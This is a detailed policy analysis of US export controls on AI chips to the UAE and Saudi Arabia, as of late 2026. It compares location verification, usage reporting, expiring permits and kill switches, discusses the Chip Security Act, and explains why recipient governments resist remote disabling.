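### The deadline for becoming a US company

In the preamble to the July rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply again to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". The list itself gives the same date, which is 270 days after the rule took effect on 10 July. Lawyers have given different dates. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, quotes the deadline as 10 April, which may have been counted as 270 days from the rule's publication on 14 July. Morgan Lewis gives the deadline as 270 days after 6 April.

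The demand that G42 become an American company appears only in the preamble. Under the binding note on the list, the authorisation "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice. BIS could therefore let the listing expire even if G42 had become an American company by then, or extend it even if G42 had changed nothing. The deadline gives BIS a chance to bargain over reporting and inspection.

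The expiry would affect only new shipments, so its force depends on how many chips G42 has by then. Because there is no limit on quantity, G42 has a strong incentive to import as many as it can before April.

Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define "U.S. company". Morrison Foerster, in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, takes it to mean a company headquartered in the United States. G42 could argue that registering a parent company in Delaware was enough, which would take a few days and change little about who runs it. American officials might instead want American investors to own most of the shares. In July 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, said that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. If it sold only a minority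 stake, Sheikh Tahnoon and the other existing owners could remain in control.

### Would American status replace inspections?

G42 already has to obey the EAR when it handles American chips, so becoming an American company would mainly make its existing duties easier to enforce. BIS could serve a subpoena on a parent company in the United States, and a court could fine the company for ignoring it. Prosecutors could charge executives who lived in the country. A company formed under American law also could not claim the immunity that US courts give to some enterprises owned by foreign states.

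Becoming American would also subject G42 to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over customer data in criminal investigations when served with a valid legal demand, even if they store the data abroad. Semafor traces G42's security system to this law, because the UAE saw the act and similar Chinese laws as a threat to control over its own data. G42 would be accepting the kind of exposure it had set out to avoid, and its government customers might object to that more strongly than to an inspector who visits to count processors.

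These powers work best when investigators already suspect something. If BIS learned that a Chinese company was renting G42's chips under a false name, it could demand the contracts, payment records and access logs. But if 500 chips had disappeared and G42's records still listed them, a subpoena would produce the false records, and someone would have to go to Abu Dhabi to check for the chips.

American officials would still need the UAE's consent for that visit, and the UAE could forbid a local subsidiary to release its logs. An American judge might order the parent company to produce the logs anyway, but would have to weigh the conflict with Emirati law, and the result would be hard to predict. A supplier government that accepted corporate status in place of inspections would have a better way to punish diversion, but it would give up one of the few ways to discover it.

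Becoming a U.S. company could also loosen the controls on G42. If BIS moved it into the same category as Microsoft, G42 would gain access to STA, its subsidiaries would be covered automatically, and it would no longer face an expiry date. It might also qualify for the November 2026 rule's exclusion for American companies in Malaysia and four other countries, even with Emirati owners, because the exclusion requires only a U.S. headquarters. In countries that BIS considers risky, G42 could then expand with less scrutiny than a local competitor would face. BIS could prevent this by defining a "U.S. company" according to who controls it.

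### Saudi Arabia at the end of 2026

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July rule. It is still in Country Group D:4, so as of early December 2026 exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there, whether the recipient is Humain or an American cloud company. An American company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia by filing a report, but needs a BIS licence to send them to one in Riyadh.

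The United States therefore has stronger verification rights in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, at least on paper. Humain's duties under the November 2025 approval should still be in force, and BIS can add to them whenever the company wants more chips.

| As of early December 2026 | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| New advanced chips | No licence until 6 April 2027, in any quantity | Licence required |
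| Reporting duties from November 2025 | Probably lapsed in July 2026 | Should still apply |
| What BIS can threaten to withhold | Its place on the list | The next licence |
| Renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence required | Licence required |

Humain will probably need that next licence soon. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that 50 of the 84 megawatts were for an unnamed American customer. At Soliman's ratio, 84 megawatts would run about 42,000 chips, which is more than the whole 2025 approval if that approval counted single processors. The real number depends on the type of chip and how much power goes to cooling. The American customer might obtain a licence for its own share. If Humain owns the chips and the customer only rents them, Humain remains responsible for reporting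 on them, even though the customer gets most of the computing power.

The assurances that Saudi Arabia gave in return are less well documented than the UAE's. The most specific public one came from Humain, whose chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in 2025 that the company would not buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and AI chips. An inspector could check that promise fairly easily by looking at equipment labels and purchase records. But the promise does not restrict who may rent Humain's American chips, and it does not bind other Saudi companies, some of which do business with Huawei.

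Saudi officials may hope the stricter treatment is temporary. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf states. If BIS copied it for Saudi Arabia without changes, Humain's reporting duties would probably lapse as G42's did. BIS could avoid that by making each company's place on the list depend on regular reports and access for inspectors.

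## What would a remote-disable provision do?

Reports and inspections show BIS what has happened to the chips, but the operator still decides whether they run. A remote-disable provision would let someone other than the operator stop the chips from running. Public debate often confuses this with tracking. In December 2025, for example, Nvidia denied in a single sentence that its processors had "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", although a chip could have any one of these without the others.

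Location verification and usage reporting inform the supplier government, while expiring permission and an immediate stop give it control. All four mechanisms in the debate depend on cryptographic keys. A chip or a company signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Who holds the secret keys | What the supplier government gains | If the connection fails |
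|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Software or firmware that answers a timed message, and trusted servers | Each chip holds its own; the manufacturer keeps the public keys | Evidence that the chip is within a certain distance of a server | No new evidence; the chip keeps working |
| Usage reporting | Counters in the chip and software to send the readings | Each chip holds its own | Figures on how long and how hard the chip worked | Readings arrive late or not at all; the chip keeps working |
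| Expiring permission | Firmware or circuits that check a permit, and a protected clock or counter | Whoever issues the permits | The power to stop the chip by not renewing | The chip works until the permit runs out, then stops or slows down |
| Immediate stop | Firmware or circuits that obey a signed order, and a live connection | Whoever issues the orders | The power to stop the chip at once | The order does not arrive; the chip keeps working |

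### Locating a chip by signal delay

Most American proposals for location verification rely on timing a message, often called a ping. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number to sign, as an inspector might to confirm a chip's identity, and records how long the signed answer takes to arrive. Nobody can predict the number, so the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

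greatest distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than that. Cables rarely run straight, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. If queues and signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal spent only 6 travelling, and the chip is at most 600 km away. But the server can't separate travelling time from waiting time, so it has to allow for the full 1,000 km. Network delay therefore widens the area in which the chip might be, but it can't make the chip appear nearer, because it can't make the answer arrive sooner.

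The 200 km figure assumes ordinary fibre. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use the higher figure.

| Round trip | Limit in ordinary fibre | Limit at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
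| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The closer a chip is to a forbidden place, the more precise a location check must be. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, because even a signal at the speed of light could not make the round trip in that time. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server in about a millisecond, and just signing the response might take longer than that. A well-placed second server helps, because the chip has to be close enough to both to respond in time.

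A fast answer shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a congested router. Ping checks are therefore better at confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is than at proving that it isn't. For this reason, CNAS (2025), the think tank that proposed audits of distributors, recommended ping checks as a way for owners to prove that their chips are not in China.

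### How good is the evidence for ping checks?

An early design appeared in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in the first half of 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The paper compared signal delay with satellite positioning and other methods. It found delay less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls. GPS signals are also too weak to rely on inside a data centre. IAPS thought a software-only system was feasible in the near future and estimated its cost at less than $1 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* likewise treats an update to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, as sufficient. If so, BIS could apply the checks to chips already sold.

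The fullest comparison comes from Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and two colleagues. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise in October for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The three researchers assessed physical inspections, inspections by post and by video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

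The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any of them. The result is strong for a simulation, but it doesn't come from a field trial, and Feldgoise himself said that ping checks had serious limitations. He recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

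In the earlier example of 35,000 chips, the 33,600 installed chips can all respond if they are working, but the 900 spares, the 300 chips under repair and the 200 missing ones can't. BIS would get no response from 1,400 chips, and inspectors would still have to find out which 200 are missing. But the check would save them a lot of work, because they would no longer need to sample the machine hall for missing chips.

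This assumes each secret key stays inside its chip. If someone extracted a key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so the security of the hardware matters as much as the accuracy of the clock. A check also covers only the moment it takes place.

Like chip counts, ping checks don't identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location verification can therefore help enforce the re-export rules but does almost nothing to enforce the November 2026 controls on remote access.

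### Usage reports and Nvidia's tracking software

A chip can also report how it has been used. Data centre processors already measure their power consumption, temperature, errors and activity so that operators can find faults. If the chip signed these readings, the supplier government would no longer have to trust the operator's books. In the earlier example, an operator concealed 720,000 chip-hours by recording 1,000 busy chips as idle. Signed readings from those chips would show that they had been busy. The readings would not identify the customer or the purpose of the work.

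Researchers usually call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses using them to verify how an owner has linked chips into a cluster, limit the number linked, and report the chips' location.

Nvidia has built the best-known commercial product of this kind. It announced the monitoring software in December 2025 and has since released it for free as Fleet Intelligence. Customers choose whether to install it. A small program on each server sends readings to an online service that Nvidia runs, where customers can see all their processors on a dashboard. According to Nvidia, the service also checks each processor's firmware for tampering, either daily or on demand. The processor signs measurements, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values.

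The tampering check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper chips. The H200, which the United States has licensed for sale to China, is a Hopper chip, so the service can monitor it but can't check it for tampering.

It is less clear how well Fleet Intelligence can locate a chip. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional feature that estimated a chip's location by timing messages to Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based services, which might be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. Nvidia does not promise location verification in its description of the released version. It says customers can group machines by "compute zones", meaning machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but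 these zones are dashboard labels and do not measure where the machines are.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays that the software could indicate which country chips were in, and that Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. It probably couldn't prevent much in its present form, because smugglers have no reason to install it. It could be more useful if BIS made installation a licence condition for operators and treated any chip that stopped reporting as a reason to investigate.

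Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip. Nvidia says the program is read-only and can't change the processors' settings or operation. The company has published the source code, so customers can check this. Nvidia also opposes adding a kill switch, which its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* describes as a single point of failure.

### Permission that expires

A chip with expiring permission works only while it has a valid permit. The issuer signs each permit, a small file that names the chip and sets a limit, such as 90 days. The chip checks the signature against a public key the manufacturer built in. When the limit passes, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new permit. Researchers often call this offline licensing, because the chip needs no permanent connection. An operator could download the permits elsewhere and carry them into the data centre on a memory stick.

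The supplier government doesn't have to find a stolen chip to stop it, since refusing the next permit is enough. But the thief can use the chip until the current permit runs out. If thefts happen at random times, a chip on 90-day permits would work for another 45 days on average:

average remaining time = length of permit ÷ 2

Thirty-day permits would cut that to 15 days. They would also raise the number of renewals for 35,000 chips from about 142,000 a year to 426,000, though a computer could issue them all. The more serious drawback is the risk of shutting down honest customers' chips. If operators normally renew with ten days left, their chips can keep working through a ten-day failure of the renewal service. Chips on one-day permits would stop if the service failed over a long weekend.

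A permit can also expire after a set amount of use instead of a set number of days. A permit for 2,160 hours of operation would last 90 days in a chip that ran constantly and 180 days in a chip that ran half the time. This suits chips that lack a clock the manufacturer trusts, but the issuer can't tell exactly when a stolen chip will stop.

A renewal by itself shows only that someone asked for it. The issuer could also require a successful ping check, an up-to-date inventory or a visit from inspectors. Location verification would then become a means of control, because a chip whose location could not be verified would eventually stop working. A system that lets a chip work only within an approved area is called geofencing.

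The effect of a remote-disable provision depends largely on who holds the issuing key. BIS could issue the permits itself, or let the manufacturer issue them under a licence condition that defines when it must refuse. The two governments could also share the power. If each permit needed both signatures, either government could stop the chips by withholding its own. If one signature were enough, the recipient government could keep the chips running against the supplier's wishes. In every version, anyone who stole the issuing key could also issue permits.

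The published designs for this mechanism have mostly not been built. RAND, an American research institute, described offline licensing in January 2024 as one way to make chip exports safer. In April 2024 the researcher James Petrie set out a version that a manufacturer could deliver in a firmware update. It relied on security features that, judging by public documents, Nvidia's H100 already had. Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical access to a chip might defeat a firmware-only system, but thought it could be expensive to do so reliably across thousands of chips. His design of September 2025 would build thousands of separate permit checks into each new chip, so that disabling one would achieve little. This would require hardware changes, so it could not protect chips already in use.

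### An immediate stop

Most people use "kill switch" to mean an immediate stop. Someone outside the data centre sends a signed order over the network, and the chip checks the signature and shuts down or slows down. If the supplier government discovered that an operator was training a model for a Chinese military laboratory, it could act within seconds, whereas refusing to renew might take weeks to have any effect.

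However, a disable order works only if it reaches the chip. It would easily stop a cooperative operator with a well-connected data centre, but that operator might also stop if asked. The hardest person to stop would be a smuggler who kept the chips off the internet. Permission that expires is much better suited to countering smuggling, because the chip stops working unless it receives a renewal.

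A designer could make the chip shut down whenever it lost contact with the issuer. That would disable a smuggled chip kept offline, but it would amount to an expiring permit that lasted only minutes or seconds. A damaged submarine cable could shut down a hospital's computers as well as a weapons laboratory's. Anyone who obtained the key for ordering an immediate shutdown could also disable every chip that accepted it, so all the manufacturer's customers would depend on that key staying secure.

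Some operators can already stop chips remotely without any special hardware. Cloud companies manage their servers over a network, so Microsoft's administrators could presumably shut down its machines in the UAE from another country. If BIS could lawfully order Microsoft to do so, the US government could in effect disable them remotely. The government's power over G42's machines is weaker, because the people who run them are in Abu Dhabi and answer to an Emirati company.

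### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, the main American bill on chip tracking, in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) carried a report in July that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include it.

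The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the bill contained the Chip Security Act and still needed a vote in both chambers. As of 9 December 2026, the Act is therefore close to becoming law but not yet in force.

Huizenga drafted a full text of the provision in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), but the negotiators may have changed the wording since. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data centre chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone unlawfully to a country under an American arms embargo, or to another country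 that the department names.

The text would therefore require verification, but not necessarily by ping. The department could choose among:

- periodic audits or inventories on site;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps them under its continuous control or from another body the department considers reliable;
- ping checks through a trusted server, using software or firmware;
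- other methods, or combinations of them, that give significant confidence.

The provision could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. Microsoft might qualify to make declarations about its chips in the UAE, while G42 would have to accept ping checks, which would give G42 another reason to become an American company.

The June text does not require remote disabling. One clause says that nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Another says the same about location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But neither clause forbids the department from requiring a kill switch under its other powers, and the text expressly leaves the department's other enforcement powers under the 2018 Act unchanged.

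The text would also require the department to assess possible mechanisms and their costs before making its rules. Two years after enactment, the department would begin annual assessments of stronger mechanisms. These assessments must cover ways to prevent tampering and may cover ways to prevent unauthorised use. The department could then require the stronger mechanisms, after considering risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

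If the President signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the June text would produce this timetable:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 18 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 16 September 2027 |
| Final rules and the requirement itself | 20 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 20 December 2028 |

The requirement would apply when someone ships or transfers a chip. An operator that received its chips before the rules took effect would not have to add a mechanism unless the chips moved or changed user or use. The department could still verify where those chips were and who owned them. G42 can import chips without limit until April 2027, and most of the chips it imports by then would arrive before any requirement took effect.

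Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these deadlines are too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point about audits is sound and also applies to end-use checks. The wording also loosened between March and June. The committee's version applied the duty "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text applies it only as far as is consistent with the department's own recommendations, so the department could weaken the requirement by writing weak recommendations.

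Supporters and opponents have also disagreed about who would see the location data. The CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, says the data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The department may choose to run the system that way, but the June text would let it keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. It could also require a report, after a reasonable time for repairs, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was in a permitted place.

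There is also disagreement about whether ping checks would be ready in time. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's own representatives had told him the company could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. The private demonstrations reported in The Standard make Foster's account plausible, at least for Nvidia's newer chips. The association's objection may be more valid for smaller chip designers, which would have to build a similar system from scratch. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but only after meeting other conditions and giving Congress 30 days' notice.

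### Does any published agreement require remote disable?

The main published American terms do not require chips to be remotely stoppable. The January 2026 rule for China relies on certificates, laboratory tests and customer screening. The 2024 terms for data centres relied on reports, security plans and visits, and the July 2026 rule for the UAE added no such duties. The public summaries of the American agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia mention safeguards against diversion but not remote shutdown.

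This isn't conclusive, because individual licences and the detailed terms of the Gulf agreements are secret. The "rigorous" requirements that the Commerce Department set for G42 and Humain in November 2025 could in principle include a duty to shut down on request.

The terms of the G42 and Humain approvals are unlikely to include a kill switch in the chip itself. In December 2025, a few weeks after the approvals, Nvidia denied that its processors had one. If the denial was accurate, the United States could not have required either company to use such a switch at that time. It could have required them to turn off their own servers on BIS's order. This needs no new hardware, but the companies' staff would have to carry out the order.

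## Why do recipients resist remote disabling?

The main published American terms do not require a kill switch, but recipients objected to the idea before any government asked them to accept one. In July 2025, China made the most formal complaint, about the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The Trump administration had just reversed an effective ban on selling it.

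### China's questions about the H20

On 21 July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that foreign manufacturers could build backdoors into chips and use remote signals to control devices. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems in sensitive posts. Two days later, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

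The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. According to the CAC, American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents. Its statement did not name the experts or describe anything found in an H20 chip.

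Nvidia denied that evening that its chips had backdoors or let anyone control them remotely. The summons was not itself a penalty, and the likely fines were at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The American memory chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after the review began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

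Pressure then came from Chinese media. News outlets around the world reported that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had published a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that it was a WeChat post by one of the paper's commentary editors and never appeared in print, where it would have carried much more authority. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, went further, alleging that the chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

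As a result, Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

The Chinese suspicion had some basis in American politics. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the original Chip Security Act would have had officials assess whether chips also needed a kill switch or a way to degrade their performance. Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China*, citing Reuters, reports that Representative Bill Foster also planned a bill to make unlicensed chips "useless". Both were proposals, and neither is evidence that the H20 had such a feature.

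Beijing also had an industrial reason to discourage purchases of the H20, since every order Nvidia lost could go to a Chinese chipmaker. Its later conduct suggests that security was one consideration among several. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was considering letting Alibaba, ByteDance and others buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's stronger H200s, less than half of what Chinese firms had requested. If Beijing were certain that Washington could switch those chips off, it would be unlikely to let its leading AI companies depend on them. It might still accept the risk for commercial training but not for ministries, which is roughly the distinction made in the 2025 notices.

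### Control over essential services

A foreign government that can shut down a data centre could disrupt the hospitals and tax offices that depend on it. Nvidia made a version of this argument in an August 2025 post, published in English and Chinese. The post listed CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of its processors, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

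The list suggests a wider danger than the American proposals would create. Huizenga's June 2026 text does not direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms on chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres, which would leave out most scanners and radars. The objection is stronger for a hospital that runs its diagnostic software on rented AI servers.

In December 2021 an Emirati official said the UAE was suspending talks with the United States on buying F-35 fighter jets, and gave "sovereign operational restrictions" as one reason, along with technical requirements and cost. This does not show how the UAE views remotely disabling chips. Malaysia's statements of late 2026 dealt with customers, exports and investment, and the public Saudi and Emirati promises dealt with diversion and security, so they do not show those governments' views on remote disabling either.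 India's public dispute with the United States over inspection, described below, was about weapons.

### A dispute about something else

Recipients also fear that the supplier would use a switch for leverage in a dispute unrelated to chips. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, voiced this fear about the F-35 fighter jet in March 2025. He said he regretted his part in choosing it and could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if it refused.

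Rumours of an F-35 kill switch spread across Europe just after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was none. The Swiss defence ministry said it could fly its jets without American consent, but acknowledged that modern Western fighters depend on American systems for secure communications and navigation. Nobody has shown that the United States has ever remotely disabled an ally's F-35.

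In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that the sanctioned official had been disconnected, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended services to the court itself.

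After one official lost one account, other European institutions feared that a whole organisation could lose everything. The court responded by deciding to replace Microsoft's office software with a German package, as the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025.

A similar dispute was under way in November 2026 over Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for government users. The news roundup *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had complained that curbs on the network were hampering Ukraine's drone defences. SpaceX denied throttling it. Users can find it hard to tell a deliberate restriction from a fault, so a kill switch could cause distrust even if nobody ever used it.

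### A new target for attackers

A stolen shutdown key would endanger every customer at once. Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993, as an example of this kind of weakness. The chip encrypted telephone calls, but two federal agencies each held half of a key that let investigators listen in.

The comparison is useful, though it supports a slightly different point from Nvidia's, because the flaw found in Clipper let users evade official control rather than letting criminals break into other people's calls. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze examined the field that the chip attached to each call to identify its key. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the field, so a computer could try the 65,536 possible values until a false field passed, which took about 40 minutes on average. The user could then make a call that the government could not decrypt. Few customers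 bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the scheme.

A badly designed remote off switch for AI chips might leave honest customers exposed while smugglers got around it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects more broadly that even a required tracking mechanism could introduce vulnerabilities. Tracking is less risky, because an attacker who takes over a location service learns where the chips are but can't use it to disable them.

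### Interrupted service and idle investment

Operators sell reliability, and a switch can misfire. The danger is easy to misjudge because training a large model ties thousands of chips together, and one failure can halt the whole job. Suppose that 10,000 chips must each renew a permit, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistaken refusal:

chance of at least one mistaken refusal = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

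Scattered mistakes would add little to the interruptions operators already handle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and restarted from saved copies of the work. But a failure at the issuer could stop every customer's chips at once, leaving no spare machines to move the work to. Newsroom America's roundup mentions a Microsoft outage, not caused by an attack, that disrupted email worldwide and sent traders back to phone and fax.

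The operator also loses money while chips are idle. If it bought 35,000 processors at $50,000 each, a hypothetical but plausible price, it has spent $1.75 billion. Spread over five years, that purchase works out to about $29 million for each month the chips are idle, before interest or compensation to customers. A lender would also notice that a foreign official could suspend the borrower's income.

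An Indian company has already lost access to software it had paid for. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, a refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services. Nayara complained that it held "fully paid-up licenses" and went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Nayara lost its email because of a European decision, although India had not adopted the sanctions and Microsoft is American.

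### Why inspectors are easier to accept

A host government has some control over inspections. Inspectors need visas, visit agreed sites and then leave. The host can send its own officials with them, refuse to open a room, or bargain over the next visit if the last one went badly. The chips keep running during these disputes. If the chips instead need a permit that expires, they stop working unless the dispute is settled in time, so delay favors the supplier.

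Governments have still resisted inspection. China scheduled checks so slowly that BIS was left with a backlog of unchecked companies, which led to the 2022 listings. Checks in Russia stopped. India argued with the United States for years over checks on American weapons. When the two governments announced a text in July 2009, opposition members walked out of the Indian parliament. The foreign minister, S. M. Krishna, defended the agreement by stressing that India would help decide the verification procedure.

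These cases support only part of the argument for inspectors. India eventually accepted checks because it could negotiate how they worked, and China allowed more visits once its companies began losing trade because of refusals. But inspectors see buildings, staff and perhaps customer records, while a permit system can work without anyone entering the site. A defence ministry that cares more about secrecy than about interruptions might therefore prefer a permit, though a serious dispute with the issuer could change that.

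### What supporters of technical controls reply

Some objections are to bad designs, and supporters of technical controls have answers to them. An agreement could limit shutdown to a few events, such as theft or proven transfer to an embargoed country. Few owners would mind a switch that could be used only after a theft. In 2022, for example, Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, and CNN reported that the machines had been locked remotely by the time they reached Chechnya.

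An agreement can narrowly define when the supplier may disable the chips, but a supplier that holds the key can still disable them outside those terms. Denmark worried that an ally might stop keeping its promises, and a promise to use the key only in narrow circumstances would not resolve that worry.

Sharing the keys deals with this more directly. Suppose the supplier government, the recipient government and a neutral body each hold one key, and any two of them can sign to renew a permit. The supplier could then stop the chips only if the neutral body also refused to sign, because otherwise the recipient and the neutral body could renew the permit without it. The Clipper scheme also split its keys, but between two agencies of the same government, which would not reassure a foreign buyer. The two governments would still have to find a neutral body that both trusted and that could decide quickly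 enough to matter.

Independent oversight could also come from a court or a standing panel that hears from the recipient before any shutdown. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A chipmaker could make a similar promise, but a US court would hear the case under US law, and judges there usually give the President considerable latitude on national security.

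The most practical response is to verify chips' location without adding a way to disable them remotely. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have moved toward this approach. FDD Action, which is urging Congress to pass the bill, stressed in its *Action Alert* (2026) a clause meant to ensure that the mechanisms "do not affect the functionality of advanced chips". The bill's June text also requires the department to clarify how the rules would work in countries with data localisation or privacy laws, and to be flexible where those laws require it.

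Nvidia accepts this distinction in its own business. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its read-only monitoring software, which had been optional. The software would let those customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data centre processors and that visits to customers' sites would continue.

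Location checks avoid the risk of a shutdown, but they would not satisfy China. Fortune (2025) reported that the CAC's concerns included tracking as well as remote shutdown, and the agency acted when the American government was publicly recommending only location verification. Recipients may also doubt that tracking will stay separate from disabling. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced processor to have a verified licence to operate before it could connect.

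The supplier could offer more chips in return. The June text would have the department recommend whether countries could receive chips under looser rules if the chips carried security mechanisms. Because the text only requires recommendations, a recipient would be wise to get the extra supply in writing before accepting the mechanism. The bargain could appeal to Malaysia, whose operators have needed licences since November. China has much less to gain, because Congress is moving to tighten restrictions on sales to it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that one of the bills joining the defence package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and a location check would not lift the ban.

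### What a refusal leaves in the supplier's hands

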